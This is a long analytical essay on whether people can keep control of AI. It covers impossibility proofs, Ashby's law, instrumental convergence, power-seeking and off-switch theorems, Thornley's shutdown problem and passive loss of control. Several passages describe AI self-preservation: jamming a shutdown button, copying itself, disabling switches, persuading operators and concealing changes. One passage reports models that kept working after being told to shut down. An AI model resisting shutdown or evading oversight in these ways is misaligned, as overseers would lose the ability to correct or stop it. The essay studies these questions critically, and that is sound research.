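People can decide how much freedom to give a learning system even when they cannot foresee how it will develop. *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (van de Poel, 2023) starts from three causes of unintended effects: developers may be careless, they may lack knowledge that nobody could have had, or the outcome may depend on events and choices that have not yet happened. More careful design helps with the first cause but not much with the other two, which van de Poel thinks affect AI more than most technologies.

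Van de Poel therefore proposes treating the introduction of AI as an experiment, in which people accept some surprises and make sure they can respond to them. This requires "meta-values", which apply to the way a system changes over time. People should be able to monitor the changes, understand them, hold someone accountable for them and reverse them. For example, a system could store earlier versions of itself so that its operators can restore one that worked. Van de Poel wants designers to build in these requirements so that learning cannot remove them. In a trained network, that probably means putting them in the surrounding code, since further training can change anything in the weights.

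Designers usually try to limit what users can do with a machine. Van de Poel doesn't object to limits such as a chainsaw that runs only while the user presses two switches, which keeps both hands away from the chain. But if a system prevents people from departing from the designers' plan, they can't step in when the plan fails. Van de Poel accepts that the freedom to depart from the plan allows some misuse, and would decide case by case how much freedom to permit.

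The proposal resembles the feedback example, in which frequent measurement and correction made up for the lack of a forecast, and it has the same limits. Van de Poel asks only that people be able to reverse changes in the system, and considers it unrealistic to demand that they be able to reverse all its effects. Restoring last week's version of an email agent does not bring back the emails it deleted. An experiment is also a reasonable way to learn only if people can tolerate its worst result. Van de Poel regards an AI takeover as an unrealistic worry for the foreseeable future, so the proposal offers little protection against a system that conceals how it has changed or prevents its operators from restoring an earlier version.

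## What mathematical impossibility results show about control

Unlike tests of existing systems, a proof about control could also cover systems that nobody has built yet. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) sets out to prove that nobody can fully control advanced AI. It distinguishes four kinds of control and argues that none of them gives people both complete control and complete safety.

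### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy's argument against literal obedience rests on a single order, "Disobey!" A machine given this order disobeys whether or not it complies, so he concludes that it is out of control. He models the argument on the sentence "This sentence is false". He distinguishes the order from "draw a four-sided triangle", which nobody can carry out but which does not contradict itself by demanding disobedience.

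The argument shows that no machine can carry out every sentence phrased as an order. No soldier can either, but a sergeant who shouts "Disobey!" has not lost control of the platoon. Control, as Chin and colleagues define it, requires plausible goals, and "Disobey!" does not describe any state of the world that the speaker wants. A user who gives a machine this order has lost no control if the machine asks what the user means and stops when the user next says "Stop".

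At the other extreme, Yudkowsky once proposed that a machine act on the wishes people would have if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that the machine would then serve an imagined, wiser humanity at the expense of the present one. People today would have to accept values they do not share, or let the machine change them until they do. His worry about this one proposal is reasonable, but he predicts the outcome without proving it.

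Yampolskiy treats the two kinds in between as compromises. He draws a graph in which a system's autonomy rises with its capability while human control falls. The curves illustrate his view but are not based on data, and they leave out agents whose autonomy makes them easier to supervise. He accepts that people could trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". His conclusion that control is impossible therefore depends on his demand for complete safety.

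### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy also argues that researchers should have established whether AI can be controlled before working on how to control it. He writes that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, but he found no rigorous argument that people can control highly capable AI, even in principle. He quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks early failures are weak evidence that a problem is hard, unless they lead to a proof that it is impossible.

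As a rule of caution, it makes sense to demand that the builders of a system that could kill everyone show they can control it before they switch it on. But the lack of a proof that control is possible does not prove that it is impossible. According to Yudkowsky, a proof of impossibility would have to show that an AI cannot repeatedly modify itself while keeping its goals stable, with a low total risk of failure that people can know in advance. An argument against perfect control does not meet that standard, because the standard allows some risk of failure.

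Another proof that Yampolskiy quotes concerns all AI systems together. Suppose developers have proved that their program is safe. Somebody could still extract the code, remove the safeguards and distribute the altered version so widely that nobody can recall it. A safe design therefore can't protect the world from people who alter a copy or build a different system. But the developers still control their own program, so the proof does not show that control of an autonomous system must fail.

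### A harm checker for every program

The best-known mathematical argument is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). It builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

To see why, suppose such a program existed. A programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which takes any program's code, checks whether that program stops when run on its own code, and then does the opposite. The contrary program runs forever if the answer is that the other program stops, and stops if the answer is that it runs forever. If the programmer runs the contrary program on its own code, either answer will be wrong.

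Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm:

1. Suppose that a checker can take any program and input, always finishes, and always correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where T cannot hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches its harmful part only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise it does not.
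4. The checker's report on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. Since no program can solve the halting problem, no such checker can exist.

Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result in 1953. He showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a certain property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Rice's theorem applies only to what programs do, so a checker can still easily tell whether a program's code has fewer than a hundred lines.

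Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs to AI by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Deciding whether to let it act would then include deciding whether any given program is harmful. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The second condition is needed because people could prevent all harm from a machine by never switching it on. The theorem rules out a perfect filter, one that stops everything harmful and nothing harmless.

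Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) called containment impossible in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an early version of the work. The published version narrows the claim to "total containment" and adds that approximate methods might, at best, make the error rate as small as one likes but never zero. Such an error rate would be excellent for most purposes, but less reassuring if the machine could search for the remaining errors.

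### Particular programs

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) argued in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to judge only the programs they are about to use, not every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and engineers have proved that an entire operating system was built correctly. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

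Undecidability means that no single method works for all programs, but it does not show that any particular program can never be judged. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that looks for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists, as Goldbach's conjecture states. Tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong with the program, and the conjecture was still open in November 2026. A proof of the conjecture would also prove the program safe.

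CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs. A person could carry out any program with pencil and paper, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and engineers could likewise design an AI that does not run arbitrary code. Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected such restrictions because they think that work on epidemics, poverty and climate change requires a system without them, but the theorem doesn't support this claim about usefulness. Still, much of the value of many current agents comes from writing and running new programs, so restricting this would make them less useful. CSER accepts that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice.

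People can also control a program without predicting what it will do. In the proof, harm is a single instruction that the program either reaches or does not. If real harm were like that, engineers could block the instruction and let any program run. They can block some actions this way, such as deleting files, but not harm in general, because the same email may be helpful or harmful depending on who reads it. This serious difficulty comes from the vagueness of harm, not from the halting problem.

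### What a gatekeeper can guarantee

Pérez-Acle examines the case where an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules, can run the code in isolation, and accepts only evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

| Rule for the program | Can the gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can the gatekeeper confirm every case of compliance? |
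|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes, by running the program until it does | No, because the next step might open it |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives | No, because a line missing from one report may still appear | No, because reports that agree so far may differ later |
| Answer every customer eventually | No, because a late answer may still come | No, because another customer may never get one |
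| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but for some programs this takes about as long as running all T steps |

Longer rulebooks do not remove the problem. Pérez-Acle proved that any rulebook that never admits a forbidden program also excludes some permitted program of about the same length as the rulebook. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper's check on itself and then contradicts the result. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, this problem was not typical. That is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for code from a system that is trying to get past the gatekeeper.

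However, the gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, not a verdict on every program. It may reject anything else. For example, a company could promise to run every program built only from a few approved commands for reading data, and refuse any other program that does not come with a proof of safety. It would reject some harmless programs, but no program on its list would break the rule. This may be good enough for a company that can tolerate the unnecessary rejections.

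### Machines that always stop

A more direct way to avoid the halting problem is to build machines that always stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output, so it cannot run forever. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a program with enough time could check them all.

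The check is possible in principle but rarely in practice. A 20-bit input has about a million possible values, while a 300-bit input, which is fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) lists the difficulty of checking as one of five barriers to alignment. The other four are the difficulties of finding, learning and storing a safe system and of keeping it safe during training.

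Melo and colleagues therefore propose checking each output as it appears. A second program, the judge, compares the output with a standard, and if the output fails, the system replaces it with a harmless one. Every output that leaves the system then passes the judge's check, whatever the network has learned. The network may become less useful. People also still have to write a judge that captures what they want, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty.

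The halting problem returns with agents because an agent runs its model in a loop that may never end. Stopping the loop after, say, 1,000 actions restores the guarantee that the agent halts, but does not guarantee that its effects stop. An agent might start a program on someone else's computer at step 999, and that program would keep running. Melo and colleagues stress that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned, but does not make it aligned.

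### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the most ambitious recent argument for impossibility in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper replies that bounded machines avoid the problem only in limited cases. It defines AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and can keep rewriting itself, and argues that no method of certifying such systems can be free of error, cover every safe system and be fast enough to use all at once.

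Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can confirm every logical statement that is true in all finite structures. The reply to Melo and colleagues applies this theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. Engineers may be able to check one finite machine, but such a system may turn into a finite machine of any size, and engineers cannot in general confirm that a property holds for all of them. This is correct as long as nothing limits the size. If designers cap the memory the system can ever use, only finitely many configurations remain and the question is decidable again, although answering it could take far too long.

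Gumbau Mezquita then applies Rice's theorem to changes in a system. No program can decide, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change. Automatic safety certificates can therefore last only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people may verify one fixed system at one moment. Methods such as proof-carrying code, which runs only if it comes with a checkable proof of safety, can also help, though each reduces freedom to change, speed or exactness.

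People who accept one of those drawbacks can keep useful control by letting the system make only changes that it can prove safe, or by checking each new version before it runs. Developers can already check each version of most current models, because the weights don't change during use. The theorem would matter most for a system that rewrote itself faster than anyone could check.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having another AI do the checking does not solve the problem either. A supervisor able to judge everything about a general AI would have to be general itself, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a supervisor may have a narrower job. A bank can cap an agent's spending without understanding what it is buying or why, and a simple program can check a proof that only a far more capable system could have found.

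*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves a related limit for AI systems that check prompts. For any such checker, there is some truth it cannot verify, even if it can take in only a limited amount of text. The paper adds that AI can still prove things nobody knew, and that its limits resemble those of humans. People have long relied on one another despite such limits.

### Eight disturbances and two responses

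Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a different kind of limit. It is the principle behind the example of the heater too weak for a blizzard. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) presents the law as a game. One player chooses a disturbance, the controller sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome.

Suppose the disturbance moves a round dial to one of eight positions, and the controller can either leave the dial alone or turn it one position further. The goal is for the dial to end up in the same position every time, which would require a different turn for each of the eight disturbances. With only two responses, the controller does best by turning the dial from every odd position and leaving it at every even one, so that it ends at 2, 4, 6 or 8.

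No cleverer strategy can reduce the four outcomes to three. Each response brings the dial to a given position from only one starting position, so two responses can do it from two at most. Eight starting positions therefore need at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 final positions. In general, if each response leads to a different outcome for every disturbance:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

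The division becomes a subtraction when possibilities are counted in bits, because each extra bit doubles their number. Eight disturbances are 3 bits and two responses are 1 bit, which leaves at least 2 bits, or four outcomes. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on Ashby's work, also subtracts a term for buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances without a response from the controller. One bit of buffering would lower the minimum to two outcomes.

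Ashby said that no invention could overturn the law of requisite variety, because it concerns arrangements in a table and does not depend on experiment. For the same reason, the table for a real machine cannot be derived from the law alone. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to miss options. Anyone who uses it to argue that people cannot control an AI system must first show which disturbances the system can cause, which responses people have, and which outcomes are bad.

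The last of these is often decisive. If the dial is harmless in any even position, two responses are enough. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they can deliver 576,000 bits, less than 6 percent of the divisions' total, so he cannot counter every movement. But if he only has to hold one bridge, he may only need to know which divisions are approaching it.

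Ashby also showed that a controller that reacts only to errors can never be perfect. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby reasons that such a controller would receive no information about what to correct if it removed every error. A thermostat, for example, has to let a room cool a little before it turns on the heating, but most people are happy with a room that stays within half a degree.

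### Controlling something more capable

Yampolskiy infers from such results that people cannot control a superintelligence. Roger Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest fully successful controller must be a model of what it controls, and people cannot model a mind that far exceeds theirs. But the theorem is only about fully successful controllers. A person who wants to control only some aspects of a machine needs to model only those aspects, just as a thermostat can control a room's temperature without a model of the furniture.

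Tools and institutions also extend what a controller can do, so people can control others without being more capable than them. Ashby suggested that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "1 man-power, and no more", though he added that the future would have to test this. The claim is plausible as a limit on what one man could personally attend to, but a dictator gives orders to officials who make their own observations, keep files and command police. The whole organisation can counter far more disturbances than he could alone. Similarly, shareholders can dismiss engineers whose work they do not understand, often with the help of auditors and rival experts.

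These cases refute the claim that the less capable can never control the more capable. They are weaker evidence about controlling a superintelligence, because the engineers and auditors are all human and have similar abilities. If people extend their variety with AI tools, they also have to control the tools.

People can instead reduce the number of disturbances. In Ashby's arithmetic, removing half of an agent's possible actions helps as much as doubling the number of responses. With two responses, cutting the disturbances from eight to four lowers the minimum number of outcomes from four to two.

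In the extreme case, controllers need only one response, which is to switch off the power. A computer can be in more states than anyone could list, but none of them affects whether the switch works. That changes if the system can copy itself to another computer, disable the switch or persuade the person not to use it. It could then look for a disturbance to which its controllers have no response. Whether people can stop a very capable system from interfering with its power switch depends on its connections, its permissions and the people around it, and none of these theorems proves that they must fail.

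## Whether goal-directed systems must resist control

A computer that pursued a goal might have a reason to disable its own power switch. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, the robot would have a reason to resist being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the same reasoning applies to nearly every goal, loss of control over capable goal-directed systems is a necessary result of their pursuing goals.

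### From goals to resistance

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful. A program that calculates digits of pi and one that makes paper clips can both produce more if they keep running and have more computers. Bostrom also held that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so people cannot assume that an intelligent machine will have goals they approve of.

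Applied to control, the argument has five steps:

1. A capable system pursues some final goal.
2. For most final goals, the system will achieve more if it stays in operation, keeps its goal and gains resources.
3. A capable system does what helps it achieve its goal.
4. People who switch the system off end its operation, and people who retrain it may change its goal.
5. Therefore, a capable system with almost any goal will resist when people try to stop or correct it.

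The third step is weaker than it looks. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money helps with many goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also value fairness and other people's welfare. Something may also be useful to have but not worth the effort of getting. Gallow gives the example in *Instrumental Divergence* of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many plans but would take time that Gallow values more.

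Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is stronger than the claim that they would resist control. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without always trying to destroy their rivals. Resistance can be much more modest. For example, an agent that copies itself to a second computer before its user deletes it has resisted its user without seeking power over anyone else. An argument too weak to show that AI systems would take over might therefore still show that they would resist control.

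### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the second step in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They measure an agent's power by how well it can expect to do from its current position, averaged over the goals it might have. They prove that positions with more options usually give more power, and that moving to such positions is usually the best policy.

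The theorems define "most" roughly by taking any assignment of rewards, shuffling it among the states, and counting how many of the results favour each choice. Suppose an agent can switch itself off or go through a door and settle in room A, B or C, and that its reward depends only on where it ends up. Four different values can be matched to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off has the highest value in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the agent goes through the door. With 99 rooms, it would go through the door in 99 percent of the arrangements.

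The result is not true by definition, since Turner and colleagues also describe a case where the action that gives an agent more power is less likely to be the best one because gaining power can be a detour.

The theorems assume a world with finitely many states and an agent that always chooses what maximizes its reward. Trained networks do not always do this, but the follow-up *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, if changing the system's parameters can redirect it toward different outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained systems will seek power for most reward functions "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". A network may have learned something else, as the cleaning robot may have learned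 to sweep under tables instead of removing dirt.

A bigger difficulty is that engineers do not rearrange rewards. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, so counting the rearrangements that would have made it act differently is little help in predicting what it will do. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to address this problem by considering only the reward functions that fit an agent's training. They assumed that the agent was equally likely to have learned any of these, and showed that it would then probably avoid shutdown in some new situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects that assumption. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even though the rule "steal only albino snakes" fits everything they have done so far. Arvan's rule about lying after a certain date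 has the same weakness.

Thorstad also shows that the counting depends on how the designer defines the states. Suppose the designer replaces the single "off" state with nine states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. Nine of the twelve final states are now harmless, so three-quarters of the arrangements send the agent to count sheep. If this correctly predicts what agents will do, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But if the prediction fails because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, then counting states was never a good guide to what agents will do. A defender can reply that developers train agents for goals in the outside world, which counting sheep does not advance. That is probably right, but it depends on what the goals are, and the theorems were supposed to remove the need to consider them.

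### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a goal-directed robot that has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human what it plans to do and let the human decide. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

Suppose the planned action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6, and −10 otherwise. Being off is worth 0. A human who never errs allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad:

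acting at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by deferring, because the human's decision tells it something it did not know. Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision 40 percent of the time. The human then allows a good action only 60 percent of the time and a bad one 40 percent of the time:

deferring = 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.4 × (−10) = 2

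Deferring is now worth no more than acting at once, and it would be worth less if the human erred more often. If the robot were 90 percent sure that its action was good, acting would be worth 8, and deferring would lose its advantage once the human erred 10 percent of the time. With these payoffs, a robot that leans toward acting gains by deferring only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

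Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it gains if it thinks its action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of what the human wants has no reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. People would sometimes want a robot not to defer. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. Their model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to defer than a fixed error rate would.

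Uncertainty about what its user wants gives a robot a reason to defer, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) observes that a robot with too much uncertainty will keep asking and be too inefficient to be useful. Learning about the user makes the robot more useful, but it also reduces that uncertainty. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), when the robot and the human each see only part of the situation, the robot may have a reason to disable its switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, a user might sensibly stop a program because of an alarming message, when the program has evidence that the message is harmless.

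The off-switch game shows that not every capable goal-directed system must resist being switched off, but it assumes a robot that already aims at the human's good. A machine whose only goal was to make paper clips would learn nothing about how to make them from seeing a human reach for the switch, so it would not have the same reason to let the human decide.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for an agent that people could stop even if they had failed to give it good goals. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the button press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that show why this is difficult. For these theorems, the agent need only act as if it had preferences, whether or not it feels anything.

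Suppose the agent expects a 50 percent chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and can reduce this to 10 percent by jamming it. According to the theorem that links preferences to actions, an agent that prefers to keep running will jam the button, and one that prefers to be off will try to get someone to press it. The theorem has six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

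This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but a useful agent can rarely be so neutral. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long run before shutdown. For a given length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one, it must prefer 4 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one, and 3 in a short run to 2 in a long one. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run, at most 6 can leave it without a preference. In the other 30, it has a reason to influence the button. Developers want agents to be patient as well as to discriminate between better and worse results, but under the remaining theorem, a patient agent will give up some of its results now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will give up more.

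An agent that leaves the button alone must break at least one of the conditions, so Thornley considers breaking each one as a possible solution. The most promising one to break may be completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People often break it. For example, someone who cannot choose between a career in law and one in music usually still cannot choose if the law firm offers another £100 a year. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra £100 would have made them choose law. An agent could likewise lack a preference between every short run and every long run without being indifferent. It could still prefer 5 facts to 4 in runs of the same length, but it would have no reason to change how long it runs.

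Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this idea in 2026, in work that Thorstad describes. They trained small agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button made the run longer. They rewarded the agents for choosing the length of the run at random and for collecting as many coins as possible within that length, and the agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, an agent that chooses each length half the time collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The loss should be smaller where people set the length themselves. The experiment shows that such training can work, but it doesn't show that it would work for a language model in an office, which is a very different setting from a grid with coins.

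Thorstad also questions the condition that the agent does not care about tampering. His dog drops disgusting things when told to, although it would rather eat them. An agent could similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The agent might also learn from the request that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering, but doubts that anyone could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough. The dog shows that an agent with its own preferences can obey. Its owner can see whether it has obeyed, but people may not notice when an agent has tampered with a control.

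### What accepting correction involves

An agent that leaves its off-switch alone may still be hard to control. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed a broader design aim called corrigibility. As Thorstad summarises it, a corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. An agent that obeyed its off-switch but persuaded its operators never to use it would not be corrigible.

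*Human Control* (2023) sets a different standard, under which an agent solves a shutdown problem if the human's expected utility is not negative. A machine that ignored its shutdown button but reliably did good would meet that standard alone, like the car that drove its passenger to the gym.

Recent proposals combine several of these ideas. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for example, combines uncertainty about human goals with gaps in the agent's preferences. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) finds that engineers have made real progress on the problem of systems resisting interruption but do not yet have a robust solution.

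### Goals chosen at random

Most versions of the argument do not define "most goals". Gallow makes the phrase precise by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires people know nothing about, so they must treat those desires as a random sample of all possible desires. In this case, no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy the agent, and knowing how much it wants one outcome does not help predict how much it wants the others.

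Such an agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for a larger computer, because getting one would delay the milk. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence, but he does find biases toward actions that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's desires, and toward having more choices later.

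A simple case shows the bias toward keeping one's desires. An agent will later choose between a and b. If it lets its desires change now, it will choose a. If it keeps them, it can have whichever it prefers. There are three possible outcomes: it keeps its desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

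A bias toward more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent with random desires will probably pull it.

Gallow concludes that the thesis of instrumental convergence is mostly false but contains "grains of truth". One of these is important for control, because an agent that tends to keep its desires has a reason to stop people from retraining it, and perhaps from switching it off in order to retrain it. But this tendency is modest, and Gallow does not claim that it outweighs every other consideration in a real decision.

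A defender can also reply that developers do not choose goals at random but train agents to finish long, difficult projects. An agent with such a project is more likely to benefit from staying on and having more computing power than one whose goal is to get a quart of milk. But developers can also train agents to respect instructions, so an argument that depends on which goals developers instil does not cover every capable goal-seeker.

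In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin challenges the link between goals and reasons. An agent has a reason to acquire vast resources only if doing so "promotes" one of its goals, as opening an umbrella without holes promotes staying dry. Sharadin examines accounts of promotion based on probability and on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither supports Bostrom's worrying conclusion. But Bostrom's argument can be stated without the word "promotes". A system that carries out whichever plan has the highest expected score will resist control whenever that plan includes resistance. Anyone defending the argument must then show that the plan does include resistance for a particular goal and situation, which returns the dispute to Gallow's question.

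### Goals that change over time

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute even the claim that agents have a reason to keep their goals. They argue that an agent can abandon a goal without ever failing to take the means to a goal it has at the time. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints on the first day and does not press the button. On the second day she stops painting, but she no longer has the goal, so she is not failing to pursue it.

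In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a critic replied that Marian acts irrationally when she decides not to press the button, because at that point she still wants a blue wall and knows that it will never be blue without the button. Dennis describes the same reasoning in a machine that aims only to maximise its present score. It will not choose an action if it can foresee that the action would change how it scores outcomes.

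Both sides can be right about different machines, because an agent's reason to resist a change of goal depends on which goal it uses to judge the future. Suppose an agent makes ten paper clips a day for ten days, but can change its goal after the first day and bake ten cakes a day instead. If it judges the whole period by its present goal, keeping that goal scores 100 and changing it scores only 10, so it has a reason to resist the change. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, both plans score 100, and it has no reason to resist. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out an odd weakness in this second agent, which would gain by switching to whatever goal was easiest to achieve.

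The same participant thought that developers would probably build agents that judge the future by their present goals, partly because nobody has a good plan for building very useful agents that don't. A co-author of the paper called this plausible but replied that the argument relies on assumptions about likely designs, not on instrumental rationality alone. Omohundro had also allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their goals. Even if Southan and colleagues are right, an agent may still have a reason to keep running while it has a particular goal.

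### Whether language models have stable goals

All these arguments concern systems that pursue goals, and a language model may not do so consistently. Gallow asks why an intelligent system needs desires at all, since plenty of technology plays chess or directs traffic without any. Cappelen and Dever, as cited by Cappelen and colleagues, hold that sufficiently sophisticated language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions. The arguments require only that a system keep choosing actions that lead to the same result, and adjust them when something gets in the way.

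An agent built on a language model can pursue a goal for the length of a task. But it takes much of that goal from the record it works from, so a new task or a shortened record can change the goal. A years-long plan to resist correction is therefore less likely than in a machine with one permanent goal. The agent could still resist correction during a task, and in tests some models have kept working after being told to shut down.

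Models may also weigh things their task leaves out. Thorstad told GPT-4o, now an old model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why this would be wrong. The answer shows a model need not read an instruction as crudely as Bostrom's paper-clip maker would. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do, because a system can describe the right action without taking it.

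### How strong a "must"

The argument comes close to proving that an agent will resist control if it prefers to keep running, understands that people may stop it, can act to prevent this without giving up too much else it values, and gives no weight to their request or to the wrongness of tampering. The resistance follows from these traits, so better engineering would not make such an agent easier to stop, because a more capable one would only resist more skilfully.

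Deep learning does not require every goal-directed agent to resist control. A robot that is unsure what people want, an agent with gaps in its preferences, and an agent that cares about a human's request itself can all pursue goals without resisting shutdown. Omohundro's claim was also conditional, since he defined drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The argument therefore supports a tendency for autonomous systems to resist control, depending on their goals and capabilities, but does not show that they must.

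The tendency to resist control is hard to dismiss because developers can train a network toward safer preferences but cannot write them in directly. Rewarding success on long tasks may strengthen a network's preference for staying in operation without anyone intending it. Even then, people would lose control only if the agent's resistance succeeded.

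## Whether people will give up control without being forced

An agent's readiness to resist matters only if somebody tries to stop it. Active loss of control requires a system that evades or opposes human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer steer the outcome, even if every machine would obey an order to stop.

Suppose a town council lets an AI system draft its budget. In the first year, the councillors check every line. Ten years later, the officials who understood the accounts have retired, and the councillors approve the draft because they have no other. They may still reject it or switch the system off, but then the town has no budget, so the council has lost much of its power over the town's money. According to Chin and colleagues, Bales uses the term "disenfranchisement" for the large-scale version of this, in which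 AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future, and distinguishes it from "domination", in which AI systems actively exercise power over people.

### The argument from superior competence

The research group AI Impacts sets out one route to such an outcome in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), where "x-risk" means a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future:

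1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give AI systems most of the decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems will also be able to take decisions that nobody meant to give them, by manipulating the situation.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people do not control the future, it will be bad by human values.

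The third step describes active loss, so the argument for passive loss doesn't need it. The first step may not require better judgement, because AI Impacts also counts being faster or cheaper as superiority. A company may prefer a slightly worse decision that costs a thousandth as much.

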